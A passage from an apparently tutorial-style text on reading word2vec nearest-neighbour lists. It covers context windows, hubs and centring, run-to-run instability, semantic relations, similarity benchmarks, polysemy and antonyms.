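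With the wide window, the nearest neighbours of *hogwarts*, the school in the Harry Potter books, are characters and words from the books' titles, while the grammatical contexts give other schools. The neighbours of *florida* change from its own cities to other states, and the window of two gives a mixture of the two.

Levy and Goldberg picked these examples by hand, and they say that the three settings give similar lists for many words, such as *batman*. They therefore also tested whether each set of vectors ranks pairs of similar words above pairs of merely related ones. On two collections of word pairs, grammatical contexts did best, followed by the window of two and then the window of five.

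Emerson and Copestake (2016), in *Functional Distributional Semantics*, give figures for a similar comparison. They used the continuous bag-of-words version of word2vec, and their grammatical contexts came from subjects, verbs and objects only. The numbers are correlations with human ratings:

| Contexts | Related pairs | Similar pairs | Nouns rated for similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window of 10 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
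| Window of 2 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Subject, verb and object | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

The correlation falls from the top row to the bottom by 0.22 for related pairs but by only 0.08 for similar ones. Part of the fall may be due to a shortage of text, since the subject-verb-object model was trained on about 72 million words and the window models on about a billion. But that would hardly explain the rise in the last column. The two window figures in that column come from another team's models. Emerson and Copestake's own window models did somewhat better, but still not as well as their best subject-verb-object vectors.

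A wide window also brings in more words of the wrong part of speech. Hershcovich, Toledo and colleagues (2019), in *Syntactic Interchangeability in Word Embedding Models*, took several thousand words that are only ever nouns, only adjectives or only verbs, and tagged their ten nearest neighbours. Their vectors came from fastText, a successor to word2vec. These are their skip-gram results:

| Word looked up | Same part of speech, window of 1 | Same part of speech, window of 15 |
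|---|---|---|
| Noun | 78% | 66% |
| Adjective | 66% | 39% |
| Verb | 51% | 41% |

If you look up an adjective and get mostly nouns, the window was probably wide. A wide window is fine for finding the vocabulary of a subject, but poor for finding words that could replace the one you looked up.

Grammatical contexts also have drawbacks. The parser's mistakes carry over into the vectors. In Levy and Goldberg's grammatical version, the nearest neighbours of *turing* were *pauling*, *hotelling*, *heting*, *lessing* and *hamming*. Nearly all are scientists' surnames, but they all end in "-ing", and Levy and Goldberg suspect that the tagger confused surnames with verb forms. These vectors were also much worse at analogies than the window-based ones.

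### Word vectors or context vectors

If you keep the context vectors after training, you can make a second kind of list by comparing the word vector of *house* with the context vector of every other word.

The dot product of a word vector and a context vector approximates the pair's PMI minus a constant, so the second list contains words that occur near *house* unusually often, much as *milk* occurs near *cows* in Firth's example. The ordinary list contains words that occur in similar surroundings to *house*, much like Harris's *oculist* and *eye-doctor*.

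Torabi Asr, Zinkov and Jones (2018), in *Querying Word Embeddings for Similarity and Relatedness*, compared the ordinary neighbour list with one drawn from the context vectors, using skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia. The top candidates for *house* in the ordinary list included *mansion*, *farmhouse* and *cottage*. Those in the context-vector list included *barn*, *residence*, *estate*, *dining*, *stables*, *fireplace*, *family* and *kitchen*. When psychologists asked people for things related to a house, rather than similar to it, the answers included *door*, *family*, *roof*, *fireplace* and *kitchen*.

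Over the whole set of words, comparing word vectors with context vectors captured relatedness only slightly better than comparing word vectors with each other. The correlations with how often people gave each answer were 0.26 and 0.23. Both methods missed most of the human answers, with an average of only one appearing in a word's top 30. On pairs that people had rated strictly for similarity, comparing word vectors with each other did clearly better, scoring 0.44 against 0.34.

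Comparing one word's word vector with another's context vector can give a different score when the words are swapped, while the cosine between their word vectors stays the same. Human associations also depend on direction. People asked what goes with *stork* often reply *baby*, but the reverse almost never happens. When Torabi Asr and colleagues switched to using the cue's context vector and the answer's word vector, the correlation fell from 0.26 to 0.20.

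Context vectors are probably most useful for finding out why a word has its neighbours. Levy and Goldberg listed the contexts with the highest dot products for some of their examples. For *turing*, the top five were *machine*, *test*, *theorem*, *machines* and *tests*, each labelled with its grammatical relation to *turing*. For *hogwarts*, they were *students at*, *educated at*, *student at*, *stay at* and *learned at*, which explains why its neighbours were schools.

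GloVe averages the two vectors of each word by default, and some versions of word2vec offer this as an option. The resulting list mixes both kinds of closeness, so it's worth checking this setting before drawing conclusions from any topical associates in it.

### Cosine or dot product

Sorting a word's neighbours by dot product gives the same order as sorting them by cosine times vector length. In the earlier example with *oculist* (3, 4), *eye-doctor* (4, 3) and *lawyer* (5, 0), doubling the length of *lawyer* raises its dot product with *oculist* from 15 to 30, which puts it ahead of *eye-doctor* at 24. If the same few words keep appearing whatever you look up, and their vectors are long, the program may be sorting by dot product.

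Cosine avoids this but may have its own weakness. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show that cosines are arbitrary for some trained models. They study recommender systems, which learn separate vectors for users and items and make predictions from dot products between the two.

If you triple the second number in every vector of one set and divide the second number in every vector of the other set by three, the dot products between the sets and the predictions stay the same, but the cosines within each set can change. If *oculist* and *lawyer* are in the first set, their vectors go from (3, 4) and (5, 0) to (3, 12) and (5, 0), and their cosine drops from 0.60 to 0.24. Tripling the first number instead would have raised it to 0.91. If nothing in the training favours one of these versions over the others, the cosine depends on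 which one training happens to produce.

For the linear models that Steck and colleagues study, the outcome depends on regularisation, a penalty that discourages large numbers. If the penalty applies only to the products, every such rescaling is equally good. In a model with as many dimensions as items, one of these rescalings gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly zero, so each item is similar only to itself. A separate penalty on each set of vectors makes the solution unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines.

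Word2vec looks vulnerable to this argument, because its loss has no penalty at all and depends only on dot products between word and context vectors. Steck and colleagues didn't test it. However, the way word2vec trains removes most of the freedom. Take one pair with error e and learning rate η, and look at a single dimension, where the word vector has the number wᵢ and the context vector has cᵢ. The update adds −η e cᵢ to wᵢ and −η e wᵢ to cᵢ. Apart from a much smaller term in η², the squares of both numbers then change by the same amount:

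−2 η e wᵢ cᵢ

Both sets of vectors start at or near zero, so the sum of squares in each dimension stays roughly equal between the two sets throughout training. Tripling one set while shrinking the other would break that equality. In Karkada and colleagues' simplified version, each word has only one vector, so this rescaling is impossible.

So cosines from ordinary word2vec training aren't arbitrary in this sense, though they may not be the best measure of similarity. Steck and colleagues leave that question open even for models with a unique solution. Their warning applies more directly to people who compute vectors by compressing a PMI table, because they have to choose how to divide the strength of each pattern between words and contexts. An even split is common, but other splits give different cosines from the same table.

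### Frequency, hubs and a shared direction

In word2vec, two words that have nothing in common tend to have a cosine above zero, because all the vectors point partly in the same direction.

Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, trained 50-dimensional vectors on a sample of Wikipedia and picked 400 words, ranging from very common to rare. All 400 word vectors had a positive dot product with their average. They lay in a narrow cone, and the context vectors pointed roughly the opposite way. This pattern grew steadily stronger as Mimno and Thompson raised the number of random pairs per real pair from 1 to 15, while the number of dimensions had a much smaller effect.

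They attribute this to the early stage of training. When all the dot products are near zero, real and random pairs have errors of the same size, so five random pairs push the word and context vectors apart about five times as hard as the real pair pulls them together. The formula w · c = PMI − log k also suggests that most dot products should be negative, since a pair that occurs together exactly as often as chance predicts should get −log k, which is −1.6 for k = 5. Presumably the easiest way to make nearly every dot product negative is for all the word vectors to share a component along one direction and all the context vectors to have the opposite component.

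*All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) reports the length of the average vector, the part all words share, for several sets of 300-dimensional vectors. In skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, the average vector has a length of 1.25 and a typical word vector has a length of 2.32. Two words of typical length with nothing else in common would therefore have a cosine of about (1.25 / 2.32)² = 0.29. For the widely downloaded word2vec vectors trained on Google News, the same calculation gives (0.69 / 2.04)² = 0.11. A cosine of 0.3 could therefore mean almost nothing in the Wikipedia vectors but indicate some real similarity in the Google News vectors.

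The shared direction can change the order of the list because it adds more to some scores than to others. A word whose vector lies very close to it has a fairly high cosine with every other word, so it can become a hub, a word that appears in the neighbour lists of unusually many others. Mimno and Thompson rescaled all the vectors to the same length and found that the most common and the rarest words were closest to the average, which makes them the most likely hubs.

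You can find hubs by computing the top ten neighbours of every word and counting how many lists each word appears in. The average count is ten, so if a word appears in several hundred lists, appearing in any one of them is weak evidence of similarity. Misspellings and obscure names high in a list are a related warning sign. The usual remedy is a higher frequency cutoff. Levy and Goldberg dropped words with fewer than 100 occurrences, and Hershcovich and colleagues dropped those with fewer than 500.

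Centring means subtracting the average vector from every word vector before computing cosines. This moves the typical score for unrelated words to around zero, and words no longer score higher just because they lie close to the average. Mu and Viswanath also remove the strongest few directions that remain, about one for every 100 dimensions, because they found that the top two largely encode word frequency.

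Centring has a small effect on agreement with human ratings. Mimno and Thompson report that it lowered the correlation on one test from 0.283 to 0.271 and raised it on another from 0.556 to 0.575. Mu and Viswanath's fuller treatment raised the Google News vectors' scores on the same two tests by about 0.01 each. It helped more when a program had to sort words into categories, raising the share sorted correctly from 72% to 82% on one collection. Mu and Viswanath describe the gains on similarity tests as consistent, but their GloVe vectors' score fell from 0.770 to 0.744 on one of the seven tests.

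I would therefore centre as a matter of routine

 and be more cautious about removing further directions. In Karkada and colleagues' Wikipedia vectors, the strongest directions stood for subjects such as government and geography, so removing them could delete content along with frequency. Reading the words at either end of a direction before removing it is a sensible precaution.

Frequency also distorts cosines in more recent models. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) studied BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. They found that cosine understated the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgements, even after they allowed for words with several meanings.

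### How much the list changes between runs

Word2vec starts from random numbers and draws random pairs, so training it twice on the same text gives two different models. Wendlandt and colleagues (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, trained it three times on about 28,000 sentences from the arts pages of the *New York Times* and looked up *international*:

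| Model | Ten nearest words to *international* |
|---|---|
| 1 | metropolitan, national, egyptian, rhode, society, debut, folk, reinstallation, chairwoman, philadelphia |
| 2 | ballet, metropolitan, bard, chicago, national, state, exhibitions, society, whitney, rhode |
| 3 | national, ballet, metropolitan, institute, glimmerglass, egyptian, intensive, jazz, state, exhibitions |

Only *metropolitan* and *national* appear in all three lists. The pairs of lists share four, three and five words, so the average overlap is 40%, which Wendlandt and colleagues call the word's stability. *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?* (2021) uses the same measure and averages it over the whole vocabulary. Other researchers use the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both lists. Two lists of ten that share four words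 have an overlap of 40% but a Jaccard coefficient of 4/16 = 25%, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

In their main experiment, Wendlandt and colleagues measured the stability of 2,521 words across seven collections of news and parliamentary debates. They used word2vec, GloVe and compressed positive PMI tables, with five vector lengths and, for word2vec and GloVe, five random starts each. Word2vec was considerably less stable than the other two. Stability was higher between models trained on the same collection than between models trained on different ones, even when one of the collections was much larger. Number words had an average stability of 47%, nouns 30% and prepositions 25%. These averages presumably include pairs of models that differed in text or method, so they don't measure the effect of the random start alone.

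They then fitted a regression to see which properties predict stability, but it explained only about 30% of the variation. Word frequency added almost nothing once the other properties were included. Rare words are less stable on the whole, but words with 100 to 200 occurrences were often unstable too, so a frequency cutoff doesn't guarantee a reliable list.

Repeated training on identical text reveals only the variation that comes from the algorithm. Antoniak and Mimno also varied the text. They used six collections of court opinions, newspaper articles and Reddit posts, and four methods, including skip-gram and GloVe. For each combination they trained 50 models in each of three ways:

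- with the same documents in the same order every time
- with the same documents in random order
- with a bootstrap sample, which draws as many documents as the collection contains, at random and with replacement

A bootstrap sample repeats some documents and leaves out about 37% of the collection. If a neighbour list reflects how the writers generally use a word, it should stay much the same from sample to sample.

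Changing the order of the documents made little difference beyond the algorithm's own variation. Bootstrap samples made cosines vary noticeably more, though less so for PMI tables, which were already the most variable. Here are the top five neighbours of *pregnancy* in three skip-gram models, each from a different bootstrap sample of 9,729 opinions from a federal appeals court:

| Sample | Nearest words to *pregnancy* |
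|---|---|
| 1 | viability, pregnancies, abortion, abortions, fetus |
| 5 | trimester, surgery, incarceration, visit, arrival |
| 7 | abdomen, tenure, stepfather, wife, groin |

Someone who saw only the first list might conclude that these judges connect pregnancy mainly with abortion, and someone who saw only the second that they connect it with prison. No word appears in the top ten for all seven samples that Antoniak and Mimno print. In some other cases, two top-ten lists for the same word shared no words. The lists for some words vary less. In GloVe vectors from the AskScience forum, *selection* was the nearest neighbour of *evolution* in all seven samples, although *human* and *humans* ranked high in one list and were missing from another.

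Neighbour lists varied more in small collections and in collections of long documents. A single long court opinion can contain many of a rare word's occurrences, so the word's neighbours depend heavily on whether the sample includes that opinion.

These collections are tiny compared with the billions of words behind the popular downloadable vectors, which should vary less. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) compared ten word2vec models on each of two general English collections and found the most variation within the first 20 neighbours. Longer vectors can make neighbours more stable, but according to a review of earlier work in *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (2026), the improvement often stops at around 300 dimensions.

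### A procedure for repeated runs

Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging over bootstrap samples, and found that about 20 samples are enough. For very large collections, this takes too much computing. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) offers a statistical alternative for GloVe, but not for word2vec. Averaging also removes only chance variation, so in the toy table *cold* would remain the nearest neighbour of *hot* however many times one trained the model.

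For a collection small enough to train on repeatedly, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Settle the text, frequency cutoff, window, vector length and similarity measure, and keep them the same throughout.
2. Train about five models on the full text with different random starts. Compute the overlap between their top-ten lists for each word of interest. If it is low, the algorithm alone is too noisy, and more text or a more stable method such as GloVe may help.
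3. Draw about 20 bootstrap samples. Sample whole documents, because sampling single sentences hides the influence of individual documents.
4. Train one model on each sample, centre its vectors, and compute the cosine between the chosen word and every other word.
5. Average the cosines for each neighbour over all the models that contain it. Don't average the vectors themselves, because each run can end up with a different rotation.
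6. Sort the neighbours by average cosine. Next to each one, give the standard deviation and the number of models in which it reached the top ten.
7. Treat neighbours as tied if their averages differ by less than the typical standard deviation, and disregard any that reached the top ten in only a few models.

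## Which kinds of words appear in the list, and in what proportions

Once a neighbour list is stable enough to read, you can sort its words by how they relate to the word you looked up. In Levy and Goldberg's grammatical vectors, the seven nearest neighbours of *color* are *colour*, *colors*, *coloration*, *colouration*, *colours*, *hue* and *hues*. The first five are variant spellings, plurals or derivatives of *color*, and only *hue* and its plural are synonyms. FastText, which also uses the letters inside each word, gives strings such as *$color*, *color#ff* and *barcolor*. In *What's in Your Embedding, And How It Predicts Task Performance*, Rogers, Hosur Ananthakrishna and Rumshisky (2018) compared the two lists and argued that asking which is better makes no sense without knowing what the vectors are for.

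### Counting the relations

Rogers and colleagues automated this sorting. They picked 908 English nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, some common and some rare, and collected the 1,000 nearest neighbours of each in 60 sets of word2vec and GloVe vectors. A program checked every pair of word and neighbour against two dictionaries, WordNet and Wiktionary, and against records of which words people associate with each other. It measured 21 properties in all.

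Here are some results for skip-gram with 500 dimensions and a window of two. The figures appear to be percentages of all neighbours, and one neighbour can count in several rows.

| Property of the neighbour | Share of the top 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Synonym | 0.45% |
| Antonym | 0.14% |
| Hyponymy (one word names a kind of the other) | 0.04% |
| Other dictionary relations, including co-hyponyms | 0.01% |
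| Shares a stem or affix, or both words are compounds | 5.1% |
| Same part of speech | 31.7% |
| Proper noun | 27.9% |
| Misspelling | 12.8% |
| Never occurs within two words of the target | 90.3% |

That works out to four or five synonyms and one or two antonyms per list. The shares are tiny partly because the lists are long. If a word has five synonyms, they can make up at most 0.5% of its 1,000 neighbours, even if they are the five nearest. A top-ten list can have a far higher share, as the one for *color* does. The three-to-one ratio of synonyms to antonyms doesn't show that synonyms are closer, because dictionaries presumably list more synonyms than antonyms.

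The figure for co-hyponyms is almost certainly much too low. Rogers and colleagues grouped them with several other relations and counted a pair only if a dictionary records the link, which is rare for pairs like *cat* and *dog*. Studies that look for co-hyponyms directly find them close together. *Using Distributional Thesaurus Embedding for Co-hyponymy Detection* (2020), which used a different kind of vector from word2vec, found *crow*, *vulture* and *sparrow* close to *owl*, and *animal* and *claw* far from it.

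The paper gives no share for topical associates or for inflected forms alone. The 5.1% in the table includes both plurals and derivatives like *coloration*. The dictionaries covered only 29% of the words in the vocabulary. Another 46% were proper nouns, and the program couldn't classify the remaining quarter.

The last row of the table confirms on a large scale that words don't have to occur together to be neighbours. The equivalent figure for GloVe was 68%, and its neighbours were more often common words.

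Rogers and colleagues then compared these properties with the vectors' performance on 14 test datasets. Vectors with more synonyms and other dictionary relations among their neighbours did better on most tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive. Vectors whose neighbours shared the target's grammatical form or part of speech did better at labelling the words of a sentence, for example by part of speech. Hypernyms seemed to help with almost nothing, which surprised the researchers because one of the tasks was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. These are correlations across 60 models, each trained once, so they don't show that adding synonyms to a model's neighbour lists would improve it.

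### Which relations raise the score

Dictionaries don't record that people sleep in tents or that pilots work at airports, so researchers have to ask people about relations like these to find out whether vectors capture them.

Brown, Yee and colleagues, in *Investigating the Extent to which Distributional Semantics Models Capture a Broad Range...*, compared cosine similarities with 19 sets of human ratings. They tested eight kinds of model trained on about 1.9 billion words of Wikipedia and film subtitles. These were PMI tables, GloVe, and three versions each of skip-gram and continuous bag-of-words, using word vectors, context vectors or the average of the two. For each set of ratings, they computed the correlation between the raters' ordering of the word pairs and the model's.

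The models did best on similar nouns and on objects with similar uses, where correlations approached 0.75. They did much worse on verbs. One of the best skip-gram models reached a correlation of only 0.30 on one set of verb pairs, and 0.39 after the researchers removed pairs containing *do*, *get*, *give*, *have*, *make* or *take*. These verbs mean little in phrases like "gave a talk", but such phrases still shape their vectors. People presumably ignore those phrases when they compare *make* with *build*.

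Correlations for colour and shape were weak, though mostly better than chance. The best correlation for shape was about 0.25. Raters agreed that a puck and a spider are likely to be the same colour, and the models may capture some of this similarity because *black* occurs near both words.

Skip-gram was the strongest model for similarity, but the top ten results for relations between the participants in an event, such as *arrest* and *cop* or *wedding* and *bride*, all came from GloVe. This is probably partly because GloVe averages word and context vectors. Doing the same with skip-gram helped, but not enough to match GloVe.

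A good correlation on such pairs doesn't guarantee that the related word will appear in a neighbour list. *Cop* can score higher with *arrest* than most nouns do and still rank behind hundreds of other words. This is presumably why Torabi Asr and colleagues found so few human associations near the top of their lists.

### What the raters had to judge

People's ratings depend heavily on the question. The two most common tests of word vectors, WordSim-353 and SimLex-999, ask different ones.

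Raters for WordSim-353 gave each pair a "similarity" score from 0 to 10, but the instructions defined 0 as totally unrelated and 10 as very closely related, and said to treat antonyms as similar. *Coffee* and *cup* scored 6.8, higher than *car* and *train*. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) designed *SimLex-999* to separate similarity from relatedness. Its instructions gave *cup* and *mug* as synonyms and *alligator* and *crocodile* as near-synonyms, then explained that *car* and *tyre* are related but not similar. About 50 people rated each pair. *Student* and *pupil* scored 9.4 out of 10, while *leave* and *enter* scored 1.4 and *smart* and *dumb* scored 0.6.

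To check that the instructions made the difference, Hill and colleagues had 100 new people rate the WordSim-353 pairs under the SimLex rules. The average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07.

In *A New Set of Norms for Semantic Relatedness Measures*, Szumlanski, Gomez and Sims (2013) took 30 noun pairs that people had earlier rated for similarity and asked for ratings of relatedness instead, on a scale from 0 to 4. The rating for *journey* and *car* rose from 1.16 to 3.00, and the rating for *food* and *rooster* rose from 0.89 to 2.59. The rating for *car* and *automobile* hardly changed, because synonyms are both similar and related.

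Word2vec does far better on WordSim-353 than on SimLex-999. Santus, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *A Rank-Based Similarity Metric for Word Embeddings*, tested the same Wikipedia skip-gram vectors on both and got correlations with human ratings of 0.74 and 0.36. Hill and colleagues' word2vec model scored slightly higher on SimLex-999, at 0.41, and they found that training on grammatical contexts gave higher scores than training on a window of nearby words in the same text. Two people's ratings correlate at 0.61 on average for WordSim-353 and 0.67 for SimLex-999, so word2vec appears to match human raters on WordSim-353 but scores well below them on SimLex-999.

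Hill and colleagues suspected that strong associations between words cause errors in the models, so they repeated the test on the most strongly associated third of the pairs, as judged by people. These pairs range from near-opposites like *shrink* and *grow* to synonyms like *vanish* and *disappear*. Every neural model they tested did worse on these pairs than on the full set. Neighbour lists consist largely of associated words, so this subset is probably a better guide to how well a list separates synonyms from other words.

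A newer model or a different measure raises the SimLex score only a little. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Word Similarity*, propose a measure called Word Confusion. They use the language model BERT to collect vectors for each word from many sentences, then train a classifier to identify the word from its vector. The similarity of *burgundy* to *red* is the probability the classifier gives to *red* when shown a vector for *burgundy*.

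| Vectors and measure | WordSim-353 | MEN | SimLex-999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, cosine | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| GloVe, cosine | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| BERT, cosine | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| BERT, Word Confusion | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

The first two rows come from Santus and colleagues and the last two from Zhou, Gao and colleagues, so differences in training text and set-up may explain some of the gaps. Word Confusion scores higher than cosine on all three tests when both use the same BERT vectors. Word2vec, the oldest of these models, still has the highest scores on the two tests that reward relatedness.

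Human ratings and word vectors sometimes differ on which relation is closest. In SimVerb-3500, a set of verb pairs that people rated under instructions like SimLex's, pairs of a general and a more specific verb averaged 6.01, while co-hyponyms averaged 4.43. *Permutation invariant matrix statistics and computational language tasks* (2022) notes that this contradicts the intuition that *cat* is closer to *dog* than to the name of its category. Word vectors tend to place co-hyponyms closer, so a reader who takes the top neighbour as the best paraphrase will often pick a co-hyponym over a broader term that would be correct.

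Another way out is to stop using a single number. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* trains a neural network to give each word pair two scores, using 71,346 pairs that three language models had rated for both properties. The researchers tested it on 659 pairs with human ratings:

| Method | Correlation with similarity | Correlation with relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| Two-score network | 0.67 | 0.51 |
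| BERT, cosine | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| OpenAI text embeddings, cosine | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| WordNet distance | 0.62 | −0.37 |

The cosine of BERT vectors tracks similarity and relatedness about equally, and neither well. WordNet, which arranges words by category, does well on similarity but tends to give related pairs lower scores. The network, which takes OpenAI embeddings as input, does much better than their cosine. This suggests that the embeddings hold information about both properties that a single cosine mixes together. However, the network also receives features from WordNet, so its advantage can't be attributed to the embeddings alone.

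### Words with several senses

Word2vec gives each spelling one vector, however many meanings it has. Cuba Gyllensten and Sahlgren (2015), in *Navigating the Semantic Horizon using Relative Neighborhood Graphs*, looked up *suit* in three models trained on the same copy of Wikipedia:

| Model | Ten nearest words to *suit* |
|---|---|
| PMI table | suits, dress, jacket, wearing, hat, trousers, costume, shirt, pants, lawsuit |
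| GloVe | suits, lawsuit, filed, case, wearing, claiming, lawsuits, alleging, alleges, classaction |
| Skip-gram | suits, lawsuit, countersuit, classaction, doublebreasted, skintight, necktie, wetsuit, crossbone, lawsuits |

The skip-gram list has about as many words for clothes as for court cases. The PMI list is almost entirely words for clothes, and none of its first nine words reflect the legal sense.

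Cuba Gyllensten and Sahlgren suggest thinking of the vector as a weighted sum of one vector for each sense:

v(suit) = f(law) × v(suit in law) + f(clothes) × v(suit in clothing)

Here f is the share of the word's occurrences that carry a given sense. Suppose the legal sense points along (1, 0) and the clothing sense along (0, 1). If 70% of occurrences are legal, the vector for *suit* is (0.7, 0.3). Its cosine is 0.92 with a purely legal word and 0.39 with a word for clothing. At 90%, the cosines are 0.99 and 0.11, and the clothing words will probably drop out of the top ten. The formula is an idealisation, and the differences between the three lists show that how the vectors are built matters as well as how frequent each sense is.

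Many researchers have concluded that a single vector can't handle words with several senses. Cuba Gyllensten and Sahlgren blame the ranked list of neighbours instead. *Jacket* and *lawsuit* may both be close to *suit*, but they aren't close to each other, and the list doesn't show this.

Their alternative, the relative neighbourhood graph, also uses the distances between the neighbours. A word b lies between a and c if it is closer to both of them than they are to each other. Two words are direct neighbours only if no other word lies between them. For example, suppose *suit* has a cosine of 0.7 with *lawsuit*, 0.6 with *countersuit* and 0.5 with *jacket*. If *lawsuit* and *countersuit* have a cosine of 0.8, *lawsuit* lies between *suit* and *countersuit*, so *countersuit* isn't a direct neighbour of *suit*. If *lawsuit* and *jacket* have a cosine of only 0.1, *lawsuit* doesn't lie between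 *suit* and *jacket*. Unless some other word does, *jacket* is a direct neighbour of *suit*, even though it has the lowest cosine of the three.

Comparing every word with every other takes too long, so the graph is limited to the 1,000 nearest neighbours. In the PMI table, *suit* then has nine direct neighbours, including *dress*, *lawsuit* and *trump*. *Trump* comes from card games and ranks only 109th in the ordinary list. With GloVe, the direct neighbours also include *mobile* and *gundam*, from the animated series *Mobile Suit Gundam*.

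Skip-gram keeps only *suits* and *lawsuit*. These separate the two main senses, if one reads *suits* as clothing, but the graph works less well for other words. The only direct neighbour of *orange* in skip-gram is *redorange*, while the other two models also have *lemon*, which reflects the fruit sense. Cuba Gyllensten and Sahlgren attribute this to skip-gram placing some words in much more crowded regions than others. Their defence of single vectors is therefore more convincing for PMI and GloVe than for word2vec. For a word2vec list, grouping the top 50 or so neighbours by their cosines with each other is a reasonable substitute.

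### Asymmetry and context

Cosine similarity gives *cat* and *animal* the same score in either order, but people tend to find a cat more similar to an animal than an animal to a cat. The psychologist Amos Tversky used such differences in 1977 to argue that similarity isn't a distance between points. He proposed that we know a great deal about each thing and pick out the features that matter for the comparison, so our judgement can change with the order and context.

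Both parts of the objection apply to word2vec. Brown and colleagues point out that people would give very different answers if asked how similar a puck and a spider are and how similar their colours are. The cosine between the two words' vectors is the same for both questions.

They also found a case where the order of the two words matters, which they call the birthday-food problem. People think food is very likely at a birthday party, so they rate the pair highly. But most food has nothing to do with birthdays, so the two words occur in largely different contexts and their cosine similarity is low. The models had the same trouble with *restaurant* and *chair*. They did better when each word strongly suggests the other, as with *cemetery* and *gravestone*.

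One reply is to keep the vectors but change how similarity is measured. Scoring one word's word vector against the other's context vector gives an asymmetric result, as Torabi Asr and colleagues showed with word associations. Word Confusion is asymmetric too, since the probability of mistaking *cat* for *animal* can differ from the reverse. It also allows for context, because the user chooses which words the classifier can pick from. With *red*, *green* and *blue* as the options, it compares *burgundy* by colour, and other options would bring out other features. However, the tests in the table above have only one human rating for each pair, so its better scores there don't show that its asymmetries run in the right direction.

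Neighbour lists are asymmetric, even though cosine is symmetric. In Cuba Gyllensten and Sahlgren's skip-gram vectors, *informations* is the nearest neighbour of *information*, but *information* is only the 1,829th neighbour of *informations*, because 1,828 other words are closer to it. This asymmetry comes from how crowded the space around each word is, and there is no reason to expect it to match asymmetries in human similarity judgements. Checking a promising neighbour's own list is still useful, because a word that ranks high in only one direction may be a hub.

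### Analogies that succeed through closeness

The best-known result about word2vec is that *king* − *man* + *woman* gives *queen*. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, showed that this answer can be correct for a much simpler reason than the one people often infer, which is that the step from *man* to *woman* stands for gender.

The program adds *woman* − *man* to *king* and finds the word with the highest cosine to the result. *Man* and *woman* have similar vectors, so their difference is small and the result is still close to *king*. The nearest word is usually *king* itself. Programs avoid this by excluding the three input words, and the next candidate may just be the nearest neighbour of *king*. Among the words Church printed, only *kings* is closer to *king* than *queen* is.

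Linzen tested this on the Google analogy questions with skip-gram vectors. When the question's own words were allowed as answers, the program returned the third word, the equivalent of *king*, 93% of the time. When they were excluded, the usual method got 60% of the answers right on average. Ignoring the first pair and returning the third word's nearest neighbour got 24%. For plurals, such as *banana* to *bananas*, this shortcut got 70%, and even subtracting the first pair's difference instead of adding it got 45%.

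Reversing the questions gave further evidence that the steps are inconsistent. If they were consistent, going from *Illinois* to *Chicago* should be as easy as going from *Chicago* to *Illinois*, but accuracy on US cities fell from 69% to 17%. The city comparison is partly unfair because a state has many cities. However, accuracy on well-known capitals also fell, from 90% to 53%, and each country has only one capital.

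The gap between 24% and 60% means the step contributes something, but how much varies a lot between categories, and one correct answer can't show which explanation applies. You can check an analogy by first looking up the third word's ordinary neighbours. If the answer is already at the top, the analogy is little evidence of a direction for gender or anything else.

### What you can infer about an unfamiliar word

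A list of neighbours is good evidence of the subject a word belongs to in the training text. *Lawsuit*, *countersuit* and *classaction* almost certainly come from writing about law. If the window was narrow, the list is also fair evidence of the word's part of speech. It gives some idea of typical use as well, such as who takes part in an event, though GloVe or the context vectors are better for this.

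The list doesn't define the word. *Crow*, *vulture* and *sparrow* suggest that an owl is a bird, but only to a reader who already knows what the three have in common, and nothing in the list distinguishes an owl from a crow. The list also doesn't establish what the word refers to. Brown and colleagues found such low correlations for colour and shape that someone who knew a word only from its neighbours would have little chance of recognising the object.

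The list is particularly unreliable about polarity, meaning whether a word is positive or negative, or which end of a scale it describes. In Cuba Gyllensten and Sahlgren's skip-gram vectors, the nearest neighbour of *bad* is *nauheim*, from the German spa town of Bad Nauheim. *Good* is second and *dreadful* fifth.

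## Why antonyms are neighbours, and how to tell them from synonyms

*Good* can be the second-nearest neighbour of *bad* because the two words differ in only one respect. The linguist Alan Cruse observed in 1986 that opposites seem both close and distant, and explained this partly by the scale they share. *Uncovering Distributional Differences between Synonyms and Antonyms in a Word Space Model* (Scheible, Schulte im Walde and Springorum, 2013) illustrates this with temperature. *Hot* and *scorching* lie close together near one end of the scale, and *cold* lies at the other. *Hot* and *cold* both describe water, weather, food and hands, so replacing one with the other often still gives good English.

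Antonyms also appear in the same sentence more often than chance predicts. Charles and Miller (1989), in *Contexts of antonymous adjectives*, argued that this is how people learn to associate *hot* with *cold*. In 1991 they counted pairs such as *big* and *little* in the Brown corpus, a collection of American English, and found that they shared sentences more often than expected by chance. John Justeson and Slava Katz reported similar results that year. Phrases such as "from hot to cold" and "either hot or cold" presumably account for some of these sentences.

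### Why training leaves them together

The word2vec loss never directly compares the word vectors of *hot* and *cold*, so training separates them only as far as their contexts differ.

If two words each have 100 equally strong contexts and share 90 of them, the cosine between their rows in the co-occurrence table is 0.90, whichever 90 they share. *Hot* and *cold* differ in a few contexts, such as *burn* and *shiver*. *Hot* and *scalding* share those contexts but differ in many others, because people rarely write about scalding weather, scalding chocolate or a scalding topic. Cosine gives *burn* no extra weight for being informative about temperature, so *cold* can easily have a higher cosine with *hot* than *scalding* does, as it did in the toy table.

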